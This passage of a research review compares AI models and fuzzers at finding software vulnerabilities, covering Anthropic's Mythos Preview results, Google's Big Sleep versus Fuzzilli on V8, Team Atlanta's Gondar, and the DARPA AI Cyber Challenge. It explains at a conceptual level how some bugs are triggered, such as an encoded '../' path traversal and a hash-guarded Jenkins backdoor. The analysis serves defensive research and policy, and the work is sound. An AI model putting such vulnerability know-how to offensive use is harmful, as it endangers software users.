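- The file has to be large. If each slice takes ten bytes (an assumption), 65,536 of them take about 650 kilobytes. AFL caps inputs at one megabyte, and GitHub notes that a fuzzer's chance of finding a bug falls quickly as the input grows.

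Reading the code avoids all three problems. A reader who notices that the counter can exceed what the table holds can work out which value will cause a bad write and write a script that produces the file. AddressSanitizer could have caught the bad write at any time in the past decade, but nobody had given it an input that triggered it. The model supplied that input, so this bug is good evidence that the model added something the older tools lacked.

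FFmpeg's developers thanked Anthropic for sending working patches (PiunikaWeb, 2026), so the bug was real. But Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn into a working attack, because it lets an attacker write only a few bytes.

Opus 4.6 found a similar bug in CGIF, a GIF library. GIF compression replaces repeated sequences with short codes and stores them in a fixed-size table. CGIF relied on compressed data always being smaller than the original. But when the table fills up, the compressor has to insert an extra code to clear it, and for some images this makes the output larger than the input and overflows the buffer. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues point out that tests could cover every line and branch of CGIF and still miss the bug, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations.

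A fuzzer could have found some of the old bugs that models find. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6* describes another FFmpeg bug that Mythos Preview found, which a file of only 336 bytes can trigger. The error occurs in the part of the library that writes files, when FFmpeg copies subtitles into a different format. GitHub notes that people who fuzz media libraries usually concentrate on the parts that read files. So nobody may have written a suitable fuzz target, and one with a few lines of C might have exposed the bug without a language model.

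### Anthropic's explanation of the skill

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and describe them as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic's announcement calls them "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills".

If that's right, data filtering may achieve little, because a developer would have to make the model worse at programming to make it much worse at finding vulnerabilities.

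However, "not explicitly trained" means only that Anthropic didn't set out to teach the model these skills. The training data may still have contained exploit code or vulnerability reports, and there are signs that it did. When the researchers asked Mythos Preview to exploit some known Linux vulnerabilities, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs of the attacks. Carlini and colleagues themselves list "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs" among the reasons language models are good at this work.

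They partly answer this by pointing out that a model can't have memorised a bug nobody knew about, which rules out simple recall for the OpenBSD and FFmpeg bugs. But human researchers can find new bugs by recognising old patterns, and a model could do the same with patterns it learned from security texts.

About half a year before Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it had trained specifically for security. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Anthropic says it "dedicated researchers to making Claude better at key skills like code vulnerability discovery". Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat a larger model, Opus 4.1, at many security tasks. Anthropic avoided work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If it reused any of Sonnet 4.5's security training for the later model, then part of Mythos Preview's skill at finding bugs came from targeted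 training, even if its skill at exploiting them did not.

Anthropic's explanation could well be right, but it's a developer's interpretation and not the result of an experiment. To test it, someone would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with security material and one without, and compare how many bugs they find.

### Theori's system without its fuzzers

A competitor's account of the AI Cyber Challenge also supports the weights view. Tyler Nighswander led the team from the security company Theori, which finished third in August 2025. He told reporters that if you removed the "non-AI part" of the team's system, "it would still function", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA’s $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*.

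Theori (2025) describes RoboDuck, a system that can go from source code to a proof of vulnerability without a fuzzer, which Theori believed no other competitor's system could do. Language models read the code, one function at a time or in larger chunks, and list possible bugs. Another model call scores each one for about a tenth of a cent, and an agent examines the top fifth more closely for around 50 cents each. For those that pass, agents write Python code that builds an input, run the program on it and check whether it crashes.

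But this process depends on a lot of software that isn't AI. RoboDuck compiles each program with sanitizers, lets an agent use a debugger and accepts a proof only if the program crashes. Nighswander was therefore probably thinking of the fuzzers and Infer, a tool that looks for bugs in code without running it. Infer would be easy to give up, since about 99.9% of its reports were false alarms in RoboDuck's workflow.

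A system can "still function" without its fuzzers but work less well. RoboDuck gives its fuzzers the inputs that its agents write, and Theori saw cases in which a fuzzer used them to crash the program before the agents did. Without the fuzzers, the system would at least have been slower in those cases.

RoboDuck also has an elaborate scaffold, with thousands of workers running at once. In Theori's testing, the main failures came from this scaffold rather than the overall approach. Theori's experience suggests that models can take over much of a fuzzer's job, but not that they can do so without a good scaffold.

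### What a simple scaffold still contains

The main objection to Anthropic's argument is that a scaffold can be simple to describe and still contribute a lot. Compilers and debuggers are the product of decades of work, and AddressSanitizer of more than a decade. Turning on AddressSanitizer takes a single compiler option, which adds almost nothing to the scaffold's length, but Carlini and colleagues depend on it heavily. They focused on memory errors partly because these are so easy to verify, and they attribute the absence of false positives in FFmpeg to having a "perfect crash oracle".

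Someone also has to get the program to compile and run, which is hard for large, unfamiliar projects. Theori calls this a difficult problem that was manageable only because OSS-Fuzz had already packaged the projects. Anthropic's scaffold also relies on many attempts. It took a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing just under $20,000 in total, to find the 27-year-old bug and several dozen others. The run that found the old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

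Anthropic's results therefore don't show how well Mythos Preview would do without a debugger, a sanitizer or a thousand attempts. They show that the model doesn't need an elaborate, security-specific scaffold, but not that the weights supply nearly everything.

Still, compilers, debuggers and sanitizers were available for most of the 16 years that the FFmpeg bug went unnoticed. They may be necessary for finding it, but they don't explain why someone found it in 2026 and not in 2016. Data filtering can't take these older tools away, so what matters for filtering is what changed between those years.

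Mythos Preview also found some flaws without relying on a sanitizer. Carlini and colleagues report several that let people log in without a password. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes another in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices. That flaw would let an attacker forge certificates and so pass off a fake bank website as the real one. To find bugs like these, the model has to work out what the code is supposed to do. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't validate such findings nearly as reliably as bugs a sanitizer can confirm.

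Simple scaffolds may also work less well on other kinds of target. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 to look for bugs in firmware, the software built into devices. Simply asking for vulnerabilities was "markedly less effective" than a multi-step process in which the agent first identified the open-source code in the firmware and later had to test its suspicions. This is the researchers' impression, not a measured result, and they didn't use Mythos Preview. But it makes sense that a short prompt would work best under Anthropic's conditions, where the model has the source code and can easily run the program.

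Bajaj and colleagues also ran what they call an accidental experiment. They told an agent to examine a driver from Apple's operating system with a decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like source code. The decompiler wasn't running, so the agent switched to objdump, a more basic tool that only lists the machine instructions, and still found problems. In this case the model could make up for a worse tool, though it still needed one.

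Anthropic has since moved towards larger scaffolds. In May it began offering security teams the tools that it and its partners had used with Mythos Preview, including custom instructions for recurring tasks and a scaffold that maps the codebase, starts several agents and sorts their findings. Anthropic presents the tools as a way to get the best performance from its public models, so it evidently thinks the scaffold matters too.

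### Epoch AI's doubts about the size of the advance

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and separated finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly a major advance in exploitation, but that its practical advantage in finding bugs was unclear.

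The figures for finding bugs look just as impressive at first. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above in May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

However, spending rose at the same time. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same bugs if someone had paid for as thorough a search. Epoch AI cites AISLE's probes as a sign that they could have. It also cites curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability there and raised four false alarms. Curl still had other bugs at that point, since AISLE later found more.

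Epoch AI sees clearer gains in what Mythos Preview does after it suspects a bug. The model raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which bugs are serious, which saves a lot of human work. According to Anthropic's May update, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated as high or critical in open-source projects. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical.

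Epoch AI questions only how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models, which it considers already very good at finding vulnerabilities. So the ability could still come mainly from the weights, and many models could have it, including some that anyone can download. Anthropic's comparison of several models on one scaffold is a more direct test of how much the choice of weights matters than bug counts from before and after a large increase in spending.

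## The view that models and tools find different bugs and cannot be ranked

Fort and Anthropic disagree about which part of a bug-finding system matters most, but some researchers who work with both fuzzers and language models doubt that the question has a general answer. In their experience, each finds bugs that the other misses, and the two together can find bugs that neither finds alone. The best evidence for this view comes from Google's Project Zero and from Team Atlanta, whose system won the AI Cyber Challenge.

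### Two bug finders on the same code

*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Big Sleep is a model-based agent that grew out of Naptime, Project Zero's early scaffold. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer built for JavaScript engines. Groß created Fuzzilli and published the comparison for Project Zero, which helped build Big Sleep, so Groß had an interest in both systems doing well.

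Fuzzilli is a much stronger baseline than a general fuzzer such as AFL. Changing random characters in a JavaScript program usually produces a syntax error, so the engine rejects the program before running it. Fuzzilli instead mutates programs in its own intermediate language (Fratric, 2021), which lets it build inputs with valid syntax and semantics, according to *Using Historical Information for Fuzzing JavaScript Engines*. In *FUZZILLI*, Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) aimed it at bugs in just-in-time compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. These compilers gain speed by making assumptions, for example that a variable will always hold a number, and a wrong assumption can corrupt memory.

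Fuzzilli and Big Sleep both look for bugs in newly added code, so the comparison is unusually direct. Many copies of Fuzzilli run continuously, and the first usually pick up a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, with a prompt to review the latest changes and write a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, a Google service that does basic crash triage and files the bug reports.

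### How 441 reports became 45 vulnerabilities

Groß counted the reports from April to September 2026, the first six months in which Big Sleep ran automatically on V8:

| | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 |

The comparison looks different in each row. Big Sleep's 441 reports include many configuration and integration problems, especially from its early months. In one case, a mechanism meant to block unsafe settings didn't work properly yet. These defects were real but had little effect on security. Counting only vulnerabilities excludes most of these defects and puts Fuzzilli far ahead.

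But the second row counts some bugs more than once, because ClusterFuzz doesn't detect every duplicate crash. In May, ClusterFuzz filed a report of a crash that Fuzzilli had found, then closed the report the same day because the test case no longer caused the crash. No developer had acted on the report, so a fix for another report had most likely removed the same bug.

Groß therefore counted a vulnerability as actionable only if nobody had marked the report as a duplicate or as intended behaviour, and developers had made at least one fix that referred to it. About 47% of Big Sleep's vulnerability reports met both conditions, compared with 21% of Fuzzilli's.

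This definition is sensible because it depends on what V8's developers did with a report, but it can undercount the slower system's finds. If both systems report the same bug and someone marks the later report as a duplicate, only the earlier report counts.

Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. If each of the 82 actionable vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either system, a gap of eight or more would arise over 40% of the time. Groß didn't compare cost per bug, because nobody has tuned either system to keep it low, so the counts don't show which system would find more for the same money.

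### Why the overlap is 25% or 60%

The two systems could have reached similar totals by finding the same bugs or different ones. Matching the bugs each reported gave an overlap of 25%, though Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate it.

One likely reason is that the systems test the same codebase while developers keep fixing it. Suppose Fuzzilli would need two weeks to find a certain bug, but Big Sleep reports it on the first day and developers fix it on the third. The bug then counts as one that only Big Sleep found, although Fuzzilli could have found it too.

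Groß therefore ran separate experiments on vulnerability reports going back to 2023 to estimate how much the two approaches could overlap in principle. The estimate was roughly 60%, which would be too high if the model's training data covered some of those older bugs.

It matters a great deal which figure is closer to the truth. Suppose that "overlap" means the share of all distinct bugs that both systems found. With totals of 45 and 37, the two figures would imply roughly these numbers:

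| | 25% overlap | 60% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 16 | 31 |
| Only by Big Sleep | 29 | 14 |
| Only by Fuzzilli | 21 | 6 |
| Distinct bugs in total | 66 | 51 |

The right-hand column is an illustration, since the 60% comes from a different set of bugs. But it shows that Fuzzilli's marginal contribution could be 21 bugs or six with the same totals for each system. Nobody could tell from the totals of 45 and 37 alone how many bugs Google would miss by switching Fuzzilli off.

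Groß concludes that, whichever figure is right, a substantial portion of the vulnerabilities could have been found only by a model or only by a fuzzer, and recommends that software vendors use both.

### Bugs that one side misses

Big Sleep's first publicly announced find, in 2024, was a bug in SQLite, a widely used database engine. It is an example of a bug that suits a model better than a general fuzzer. Project Zero gave the agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, descriptions of recent code changes and asked it to look for related bugs that the changes might have left unfixed.

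SQLite numbers each table's columns and uses −1 to mean the row's ID. One function didn't allow for the −1 and used it to calculate a position in an array, so it wrote before the start of the array. The agent came across this bug while testing a different suspicion, then wrote a one-line database query that crashed the program. The crash came from an assertion, a check written into the code by SQLite's programmers, which was switched on in the version the agent received.

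Poor fuzz targets seem to be only part of the reason that years of fuzzing had missed the bug. OSS-Fuzz had built its target without the SQLite extension that contains the faulty function, and another target had an older version of the function without the bug. But when Project Zero ran AFL on the right program, with a seed corpus that contained the necessary keywords, AFL still hadn't found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. As with the slices in FFmpeg, code coverage gave the fuzzer little guidance.

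Project Zero acknowledged that AFL is a poor choice for SQL, since most of its mutations produce invalid SQL. The Big Sleep team thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find vulnerabilities at least as well as its agent. Fuzzilli is that kind of fuzzer, and two years later Big Sleep found slightly more vulnerabilities in V8 than Fuzzilli did. The two results involve different programs and probably different models, but they suggest that models are improving relative to fuzzers. The claim that neither can replace the other may be true of 2026 systems but not of later ones.

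Models also have an advantage with logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The broken settings mechanism in V8 was probably a logic bug.

A fuzzer can try an enormous number of combinations without a reason to suspect any of them. A just-in-time compiler applies many optimisations to the same piece of code, and a bug may appear only when several of them interact. A person or model reading one recent change could easily miss that interaction. This probably explains some of the bugs that only Fuzzilli found.

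### Why more processors didn't help Jazzer

Team Atlanta studied what happens when a model and a fuzzer exchange results instead of working separately. Its system, Gondar, looks for vulnerabilities in Java programs. Java prevents most memory errors, so many of these programs' serious flaws involve a dangerous operation that an attacker can influence, such as running a system command or opening a file. The place in the code that performs the operation is called a sink. An input has to both reach the sink and make it do something harmful.

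The usual fuzzer for Java is Jazzer, which has sanitizers for these flaws. To detect command injection, for example, Jazzer watches for an attempt to run a command that starts with "jazze". No normal program would do this, so such an attempt means the fuzzer's input controls the command.

In *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*, Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 vulnerabilities in 22 projects. Nineteen were based on publicly recorded vulnerabilities, 20 came from the AI Cyber Challenge, and the researchers planted the other 15. They ran Jazzer on each fuzz target with three processor cores for 12 hours. Jazzer reached 26 of the vulnerable sinks and triggered eight vulnerabilities.

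Jazzer then ran on 50 cores for 24 hours, using about 33 times as much processor time. It reached three more sinks but still triggered only eight vulnerabilities. This run would have cost about $3,264 at cloud prices.

The extra processors didn't help because Jazzer had stopped making progress early. On half the targets, it reached 95% of its final coverage within 15 minutes. Even in the larger run, it never reached 25 of the 54 sinks. It reached another 21 but didn't trigger the flaw. It failed on 18 of these because triggering the flaw required several conditions to hold at once or an input with a complicated structure.

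A practice problem from the AI Cyber Challenge uses a version of Jenkins, a tool for building and testing software, with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor runs a command if a web request has an "x-evil-backdoor" header whose value has the same SHA-256 hash as the phrase "breakin the law". A hash function turns text into a number, and working back from the number to the text is practically impossible. A nearly correct phrase gives a completely different hash, so coverage feedback can't guide a fuzzer to the right one. Copying the compared value into the input, as REDQUEEN does, would supply the hash, not the phrase. But the phrase is written in the source code, so a model that reads the code can copy it.

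Random mutation could eventually find the phrase, but the chance of success on each try is so small that 33 times as many tries makes almost no difference. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* says, "This isn't a resource gap. It's a semantic gap." The experiment supports that conclusion for Jazzer on this benchmark, but it doesn't show that a fuzzer with better knowledge of Java's file formats would get stuck in the same places.

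### How Gondar combines agents with the fuzzer

Gondar divides the work between conventional code analysis, model-based agents and Jazzer:

1. CodeQL, a tool for searching source code, lists every possible sink. A series of filters, the last of which uses a model, removes those that look harmless or unreachable. With GPT-5, this reduced 8,262 candidates to 383.
2. An exploration agent reads the functions that lie between the fuzz target and a sink, then writes a Python script that generates an input to reach it. If the input falls short, a debugger shows how far it got, and the agent tries again.
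3. An exploitation agent takes an input that reaches a sink and tries to turn it into one that triggers a sanitizer.
4. Jazzer runs throughout. It mutates the inputs that the agents write, including failed ones, and gives the exploitation agent any inputs of its own that reach a sink.

With its best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gondar reached 46 of the 54 sinks and triggered 41 vulnerabilities, at a cost of $3,051. Fleischer and colleagues then removed one agent at a time from a version that used GPT-5:

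| | Sinks reached | Vulnerabilities triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Gondar with GPT-5 | 42 | 37 |
| Without the exploration agent | 29 | |
| Without the exploitation agent | | 18 |
| Jazzer alone | 26 | 8 |

Without the exploration agent, Gondar reached hardly more sinks than Jazzer alone. Without the exploitation agent, it triggered half as many vulnerabilities as the full system, but more than twice as many as Jazzer. So an agent can help a fuzzer a lot just by giving it inputs that reach the sinks.

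Across its configurations, Gondar triggered 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities that Jazzer had missed. For 27 of those 35, the input had to follow a strict or complex format, such as an archive, an XML document or a compiled Java class. Random mutation tends to break such files. Gondar failed on the other 11, mainly because the inputs were too complex. Some needed one format embedded in another, such as an image inside a web page.

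Together, the agents and Jazzer found seven vulnerabilities that neither found alone. One was in Apache ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. An attacker could exploit it with an archive containing a file whose name makes the program write outside the intended folder. The exploitation agent used this pattern to write archives that nearly worked, and Jazzer then mutated them until one triggered the sanitizer.

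The figure of seven may understate what Jazzer contributes. Fleischer and colleagues measured what the agents could do alone by counting what the agents found during a full Gondar run, in which the exploitation agent often started from inputs that Jazzer gave it. With Jazzer switched off, the agents might have found fewer vulnerabilities, and more would then have counted as joint finds.

The 41-to-eight comparison probably exaggerates how much adding a model helps in general. The paper's reviewers complained that it didn't compare Gondar with stronger fuzzers, and every vulnerability in the benchmark is a type that Gondar targets. On V8, where the fuzzer is specialized, the model-based system found only eight more vulnerabilities than the fuzzer in six months.

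Fleischer and colleagues also tested a simple agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro without a fuzzer. They told it each vulnerability's location and type, and it triggered 16. They conclude that Gondar's design accounts for its success and "raw LLM capability" doesn't. The credit they give the design is well supported, because the same model did far better inside Gondar without being told the location. But they go too far in dismissing the model's capability, because within Gondar two small, cheap models triggered 26 and 27 vulnerabilities, while three leading ones triggered between 37 and 41.

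### Why the credit has no unique split

If a model and a fuzzer find some bugs only together, it's not obvious how to divide the credit for them. The problem is clearer if we know how many bugs a system finds with neither component, with the tools only, with the model only and with both. No study described here measures all four cleanly, so the following numbers are invented. In both examples, the tools and the model do equally well on their own, but they help each other in example A and mostly find the same bugs in example B.

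| The system has | Bugs found in example A | Bugs found in example B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Tools only | 20 | 20 |
| Model only | 30 | 30 |
| Both | 60 | 38 |

In example A, suppose we start with neither the tools nor the model and add the tools first. The number of bugs found rises from 2 to 20, and adding the model then raises it to 60. The tools contribute 18 bugs and the model 40, more than twice as many. If we add the model first, it contributes 28 and the tools 30. The tools now seem slightly more important than the model, although the systems and the bugs are the same.

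Removing one component at a time from the full system doesn't solve this. Without the model, the system finds 40 fewer bugs, and without the tools, it finds 30 fewer. These losses add up to 70, more than the 60 bugs the full system found, because bugs that need both components are included in both losses. Adding up the losses from removing each of Gondar's agents would cause the same problem.

In example B, the opposite happens. Removing the model lowers the number of bugs found by 18, and removing the tools lowers it by 8. These losses add up to 26, but the model and tools together raised the number by 36. Each looks less important than it is because, when one is missing, the other finds many of the same bugs.

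One common way to settle on a single answer is to average over the possible orders. This gives the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a group among its members. If v stands for the number of bugs found, the model's share is:

```
1/2 × [v(model only) − v(neither)] + 1/2 × [v(both) − v(tools only)]
```

In example A, the model's share is (28 + 40) / 2 = 34 and the tools' share is (18 + 30) / 2 = 24. The shares add up to 58, which is how many more bugs the full system finds than a system with neither component. In example B, the model's share is 23 and the tools' share is 13, which add up to 36.

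Averaging is fair in that it favours neither order, but the resulting ranking does not reflect how well the components work together, which Team Atlanta considers most important. In both examples, the model's share is 10 higher than the tools' share because, with two components, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the difference between the numbers of bugs they find alone, here 30 − 20. The number of bugs they find together changes the size of both shares but not which is larger.

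The shares also depend on what counts as one component. In the toy parser example, finding the bug required the model, the Python interpreter and AddressSanitizer. If we treat these as three components, the Shapley value of each is a third of the credit. If we treat the interpreter and AddressSanitizer as one component, the model's share rises to a half, even though the system is the same.

Gondar's results nearly cover the four cases. Jazzer alone triggered eight vulnerabilities, the simple agent triggered 16, and Gondar triggered 41 with the same model as the simple agent. If a system with neither the model nor Jazzer would have triggered none, the Shapley values are 24.5 for the model and 16.5 for Jazzer. These numbers are misleading because the simple agent knew in advance where to look, and because Gondar has filters, specialised agents and debugger feedback that neither Jazzer nor the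 simple agent had. The calculation divides the benefit of that scaffold between the model and Jazzer.

The V8 comparison is limited in a different way, because Big Sleep and Fuzzilli look for bugs separately. Their combined total includes only bugs that at least one of them found alone, so it can't include bugs like the one in ZooKeeper, which needed both the agent's archive and the fuzzer's mutations. The comparison can show how far a model and a fuzzer substitute for each other, but not how many more bugs they could find by sharing inputs.

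Comparisons can still be meaningful without a unique split, because a particular decision often determines which order to use. A company that already has a fuzzer and is considering paying for a model needs to know how many bugs the model would add, which is 40 in example A and 18 in example B. The same figure matters for data filtering, which leaves attackers their fuzzers. Even if filtering made the model useless for finding bugs, an attacker with a fuzzer would lose only those 40 or 18 bugs.

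## What the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge shows once fuzzing alone is subtracted

The AI Cyber Challenge gives a rough estimate of how many bugs model-based systems find that a fuzzer alone would miss. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven automatic systems searched the same software for the same planted bugs, and researchers later tested an ordinary fuzzer on those bugs.

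### Seven systems and 63 planted bugs

Each team entered a cyber reasoning system, which finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. According to Zhang and colleagues, the systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges, which the organisers built from 24 open-source projects. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. They based most of these on old vulnerabilities but wrote them afresh so that models couldn't have seen them in training. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

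In 16 of the challenges, the systems had to search a whole codebase. In the other 32, they received a code change and had to look for vulnerabilities it introduced. Every scored challenge came with fuzz targets and build instructions in OSS-Fuzz's format, and a proof of vulnerability had to trigger the vulnerability through one of those targets. The score therefore didn't depend on writing fuzz targets or working out how to compile an unfamiliar project.

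A proof earned up to two points and a patch up to six. A system could earn another point by correctly judging whether a code-analysis tool's bug report was valid. It could also gain or lose up to seven points depending on how it grouped the proofs, patches and reports that belonged to the same bug. Submissions lost up to half their value as the deadline approached, and inaccurate ones reduced the team's score. Finding bugs was only a small part of the scoring, and the winning system earned 79.6 of its 392.8 points from proofs.

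### How the teams used models

Atlantis, the winner, combined as many methods as possible. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes its largest component, which has six main ways of producing inputs. One runs the fuzzer that comes with the project. Another has a model infer the input format and write a grammar for it, which the system uses to generate files. The one that relies most on models uses a group of agents to trace paths through the code, pick out likely bugs and write scripts that try to trigger them. Team Atlanta deliberately varied how much these methods rely on models, so that the system could keep running if the model budget ran out or a provider failed.

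Buttercup, from the security company Trail of Bits, used models only where conventional tools fell short, and avoided expensive reasoning models. Its models wrote test inputs for the fuzzers libFuzzer and Jazzer. But Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* lists finding bugs independently of the fuzzer as a second goal of the component that wrote these inputs. Trail of Bits also spent more on models for Buttercup ($21,100) than on computing ($18,500), so a system designed to use models selectively can still rely on them heavily.

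RoboDuck, Theori's agents-first system, treated writing a valid file and triggering the bug as separate problems. For each fuzz target, an agent first wrote an "input encoder", a Python function that packs meaningful values, such as a username and a password, into the format the target expects. The agent could test the encoder by passing in a recognisable username and using a debugger to check that it arrived in the right variable. Theori then reused the encoder for every suspected bug behind that fuzz target, so later agents could concentrate on choosing the values. In the runs described in Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), the system received the code without its change history, so its agents couldn't look up old fixes the way Opus 4.6 did in Ghostscript.

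BugBuster, from the team 42-b3yond-6ug, took the opposite approach. To find bugs, it relied on fuzzing and program analysis, and used models only in supporting roles such as writing seed inputs. It spent just $1,100 on models, including for patching.

FuzzingBrain, from a team led by Texas A&M University, came fourth. Sheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, describe its basic procedure for code changes:

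1. The model receives the change and the source of the fuzz target. The prompt tells it that the change introduces a vulnerability.
2. The model writes a Python script that creates an input file.
3. The system runs the fuzz target on that file, with a sanitizer switched on.
4. If nothing crashes, the model receives the program's output and a summary of which code ran, and tries again.
5. After five failed attempts, the system moves on to another model.

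A more advanced version creates five files per attempt. FuzzingBrain also ran libFuzzer alongside the models and gave it their failed inputs as seeds.

### More than half the bugs needed only a fuzzer

To find out which bugs an ordinary fuzzer could have found, Zhang and colleagues ran one on the fuzz targets that led to planted bugs. Each target got 16 processor cores for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a bug as solved if any run triggered it. Combining their results with what the teams found gives this breakdown, in which the third row follows by subtraction:

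| Planted vulnerabilities | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by fuzzing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Solved by at least one team, but not by fuzzing alone | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Solved by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 40 | 23 | 63 |

The fuzzing took 8,906 core-hours in total. Team Atlanta's large Jazzer experiment used about 7.2 core-years for $3,264, or roughly five cents per core-hour. At that price, the fuzzing would have cost less than $500. Running Atlantis in the final cost over $103,000, but that included patching as well as finding bugs.

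This test favoured the fuzzer in one important way, because Zhang and colleagues already knew which fuzz targets led to planted bugs. The teams had to divide their computers among the projects' 301 fuzz targets without knowing this.

But the fuzzer also had much less computing power. Atlantis planned to use about 1,500 cores for 12 hours on each full scan and 3,000 cores for six hours on each code change. Either way, that's 18,000 core-hours for one challenge, twice as much as Zhang and colleagues used for all their fuzzing. They acknowledge that longer runs, a different fuzzer or better starting inputs might have solved more bugs, which could include some of the 22 in the second row that this setup missed.

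The result also depends on the choice of bugs, because fuzzing would have looked weaker in a contest with fewer deliberately easy ones. Wireshark, a network-traffic analyser, contained 12 of the planted C bugs, and shadowsocks and systemd contained nine more. Judging by their notes, the organisers seem to have made most of these 21 easy for a fuzzer to find because they wanted to test patching and the ability to tell similar bugs apart. But even if the fuzzer solved all 21, it must also have solved at least nine of the other 19 C bugs.

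Java was much harder for the fuzzer. Many Java programs expect structured input such as XML, and OSS-Fuzz's default seeds for them are worse than those for C programs. Several of the planted Java bugs also made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

### What the teams found beyond that

Every system except Lacrosse, which crashed early, solved between 7 and 16 bugs that the fuzzer had missed. The total of 22 combines all the teams' results, so it overstates what any one system would add to a fuzzer.

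Some of these bugs required input in a complicated format. One in curl needed a file made up of records, each with a type, a length and then a value of that length. If a record's length is given as five bytes and a fuzzer's mutation inserts a sixth, the program treats the sixth byte as the start of the next record and misreads the rest of the file. A model can read the parsing code and write a script that always puts in the right length. Other bugs needed an Excel spreadsheet or a PDF with a particular kind of form embedded in it.

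In other cases, the program transformed the input before it reached the bug. Two of the bugs in Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, let an attacker write files outside the intended folder. To prevent this, a program should refuse paths containing "../", which means "go up one folder". In one bug, the program cleaned up the path before decoding it, so an attacker could write the dots and slash as "%2e%2e%2f", the encoding used in web addresses, and the program would turn them back into "../" after the check. The other bug was similar but involved Unicode characters. A fuzzer that gets two of those three codes right gets no feedback that it is closer, but a reader who sees that the two steps are in the wrong order can work out what to send.

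To reach a bug in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, an input had to get through a decompression step. Changing a few random bytes of compressed data usually makes it unreadable, but a script can write the required data and then compress it. Other bugs required the input to match a text pattern or satisfy a mathematical condition. Two bugs in curl were reached through function pointers, which let a program select the function to call as it runs. This makes the path to the bug hard to trace, but some systems managed it.

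At least two of these bugs, one in curl and one in Commons Compress, don't resemble those in real software. They were artificial backdoors marked with a "flag" string, as in hacking competitions. A model reading the code could easily notice the string, but a fuzzer can't make use of it, so the models probably look somewhat better here than they would on accidental mistakes.

### How much the code changes helped

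Fifteen of the 22 bugs were in challenges that supplied a code change. The changes that contained planted bugs were 163 to 1,407 lines long, while the projects had up to 4.9 million lines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are especially useful when something has already narrowed the search. This fits Semgrep's finding that models recognised the FreeBSD bug far more reliably when they saw only the function that contained it.

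However, the code-change challenges probably also contained more of the bugs that fuzzing missed. Judging from Zhang and colleagues' examples, two of the seven unsolved bugs seem to have been in code changes and five in full scans. If so, the teams solved 15 of the 17 bugs that fuzzing missed in code changes, and 7 of the 12 that it missed in full scans. They still did better with a code change, but the difference is smaller than it looks from "15 of 22". The five failures in full scans also seem to have come from a single fuzz target, so they may reflect that target more than the difficulty of searching a whole codebase.

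The help from code changes doesn't seem to have come from better fuzzing. Atlantis and BugBuster both had directed fuzzers, which concentrate on inputs that get closer to a chosen piece of code, but every code-change bug they found was also found by at least one system without directed fuzzing.

### Bugs that neither side solved

Both unsolved C bugs were in curl and required the input to pass through several cryptographic steps. One involved encrypting data and then encoding the result as text. Models made small errors at each step, and the errors added up. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting models check intermediate results with tools, which is how the agent in the toy parser example can fix its checksum. Newer models may need less help than those used in the final, which dated from mid-2025 or earlier and included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3.

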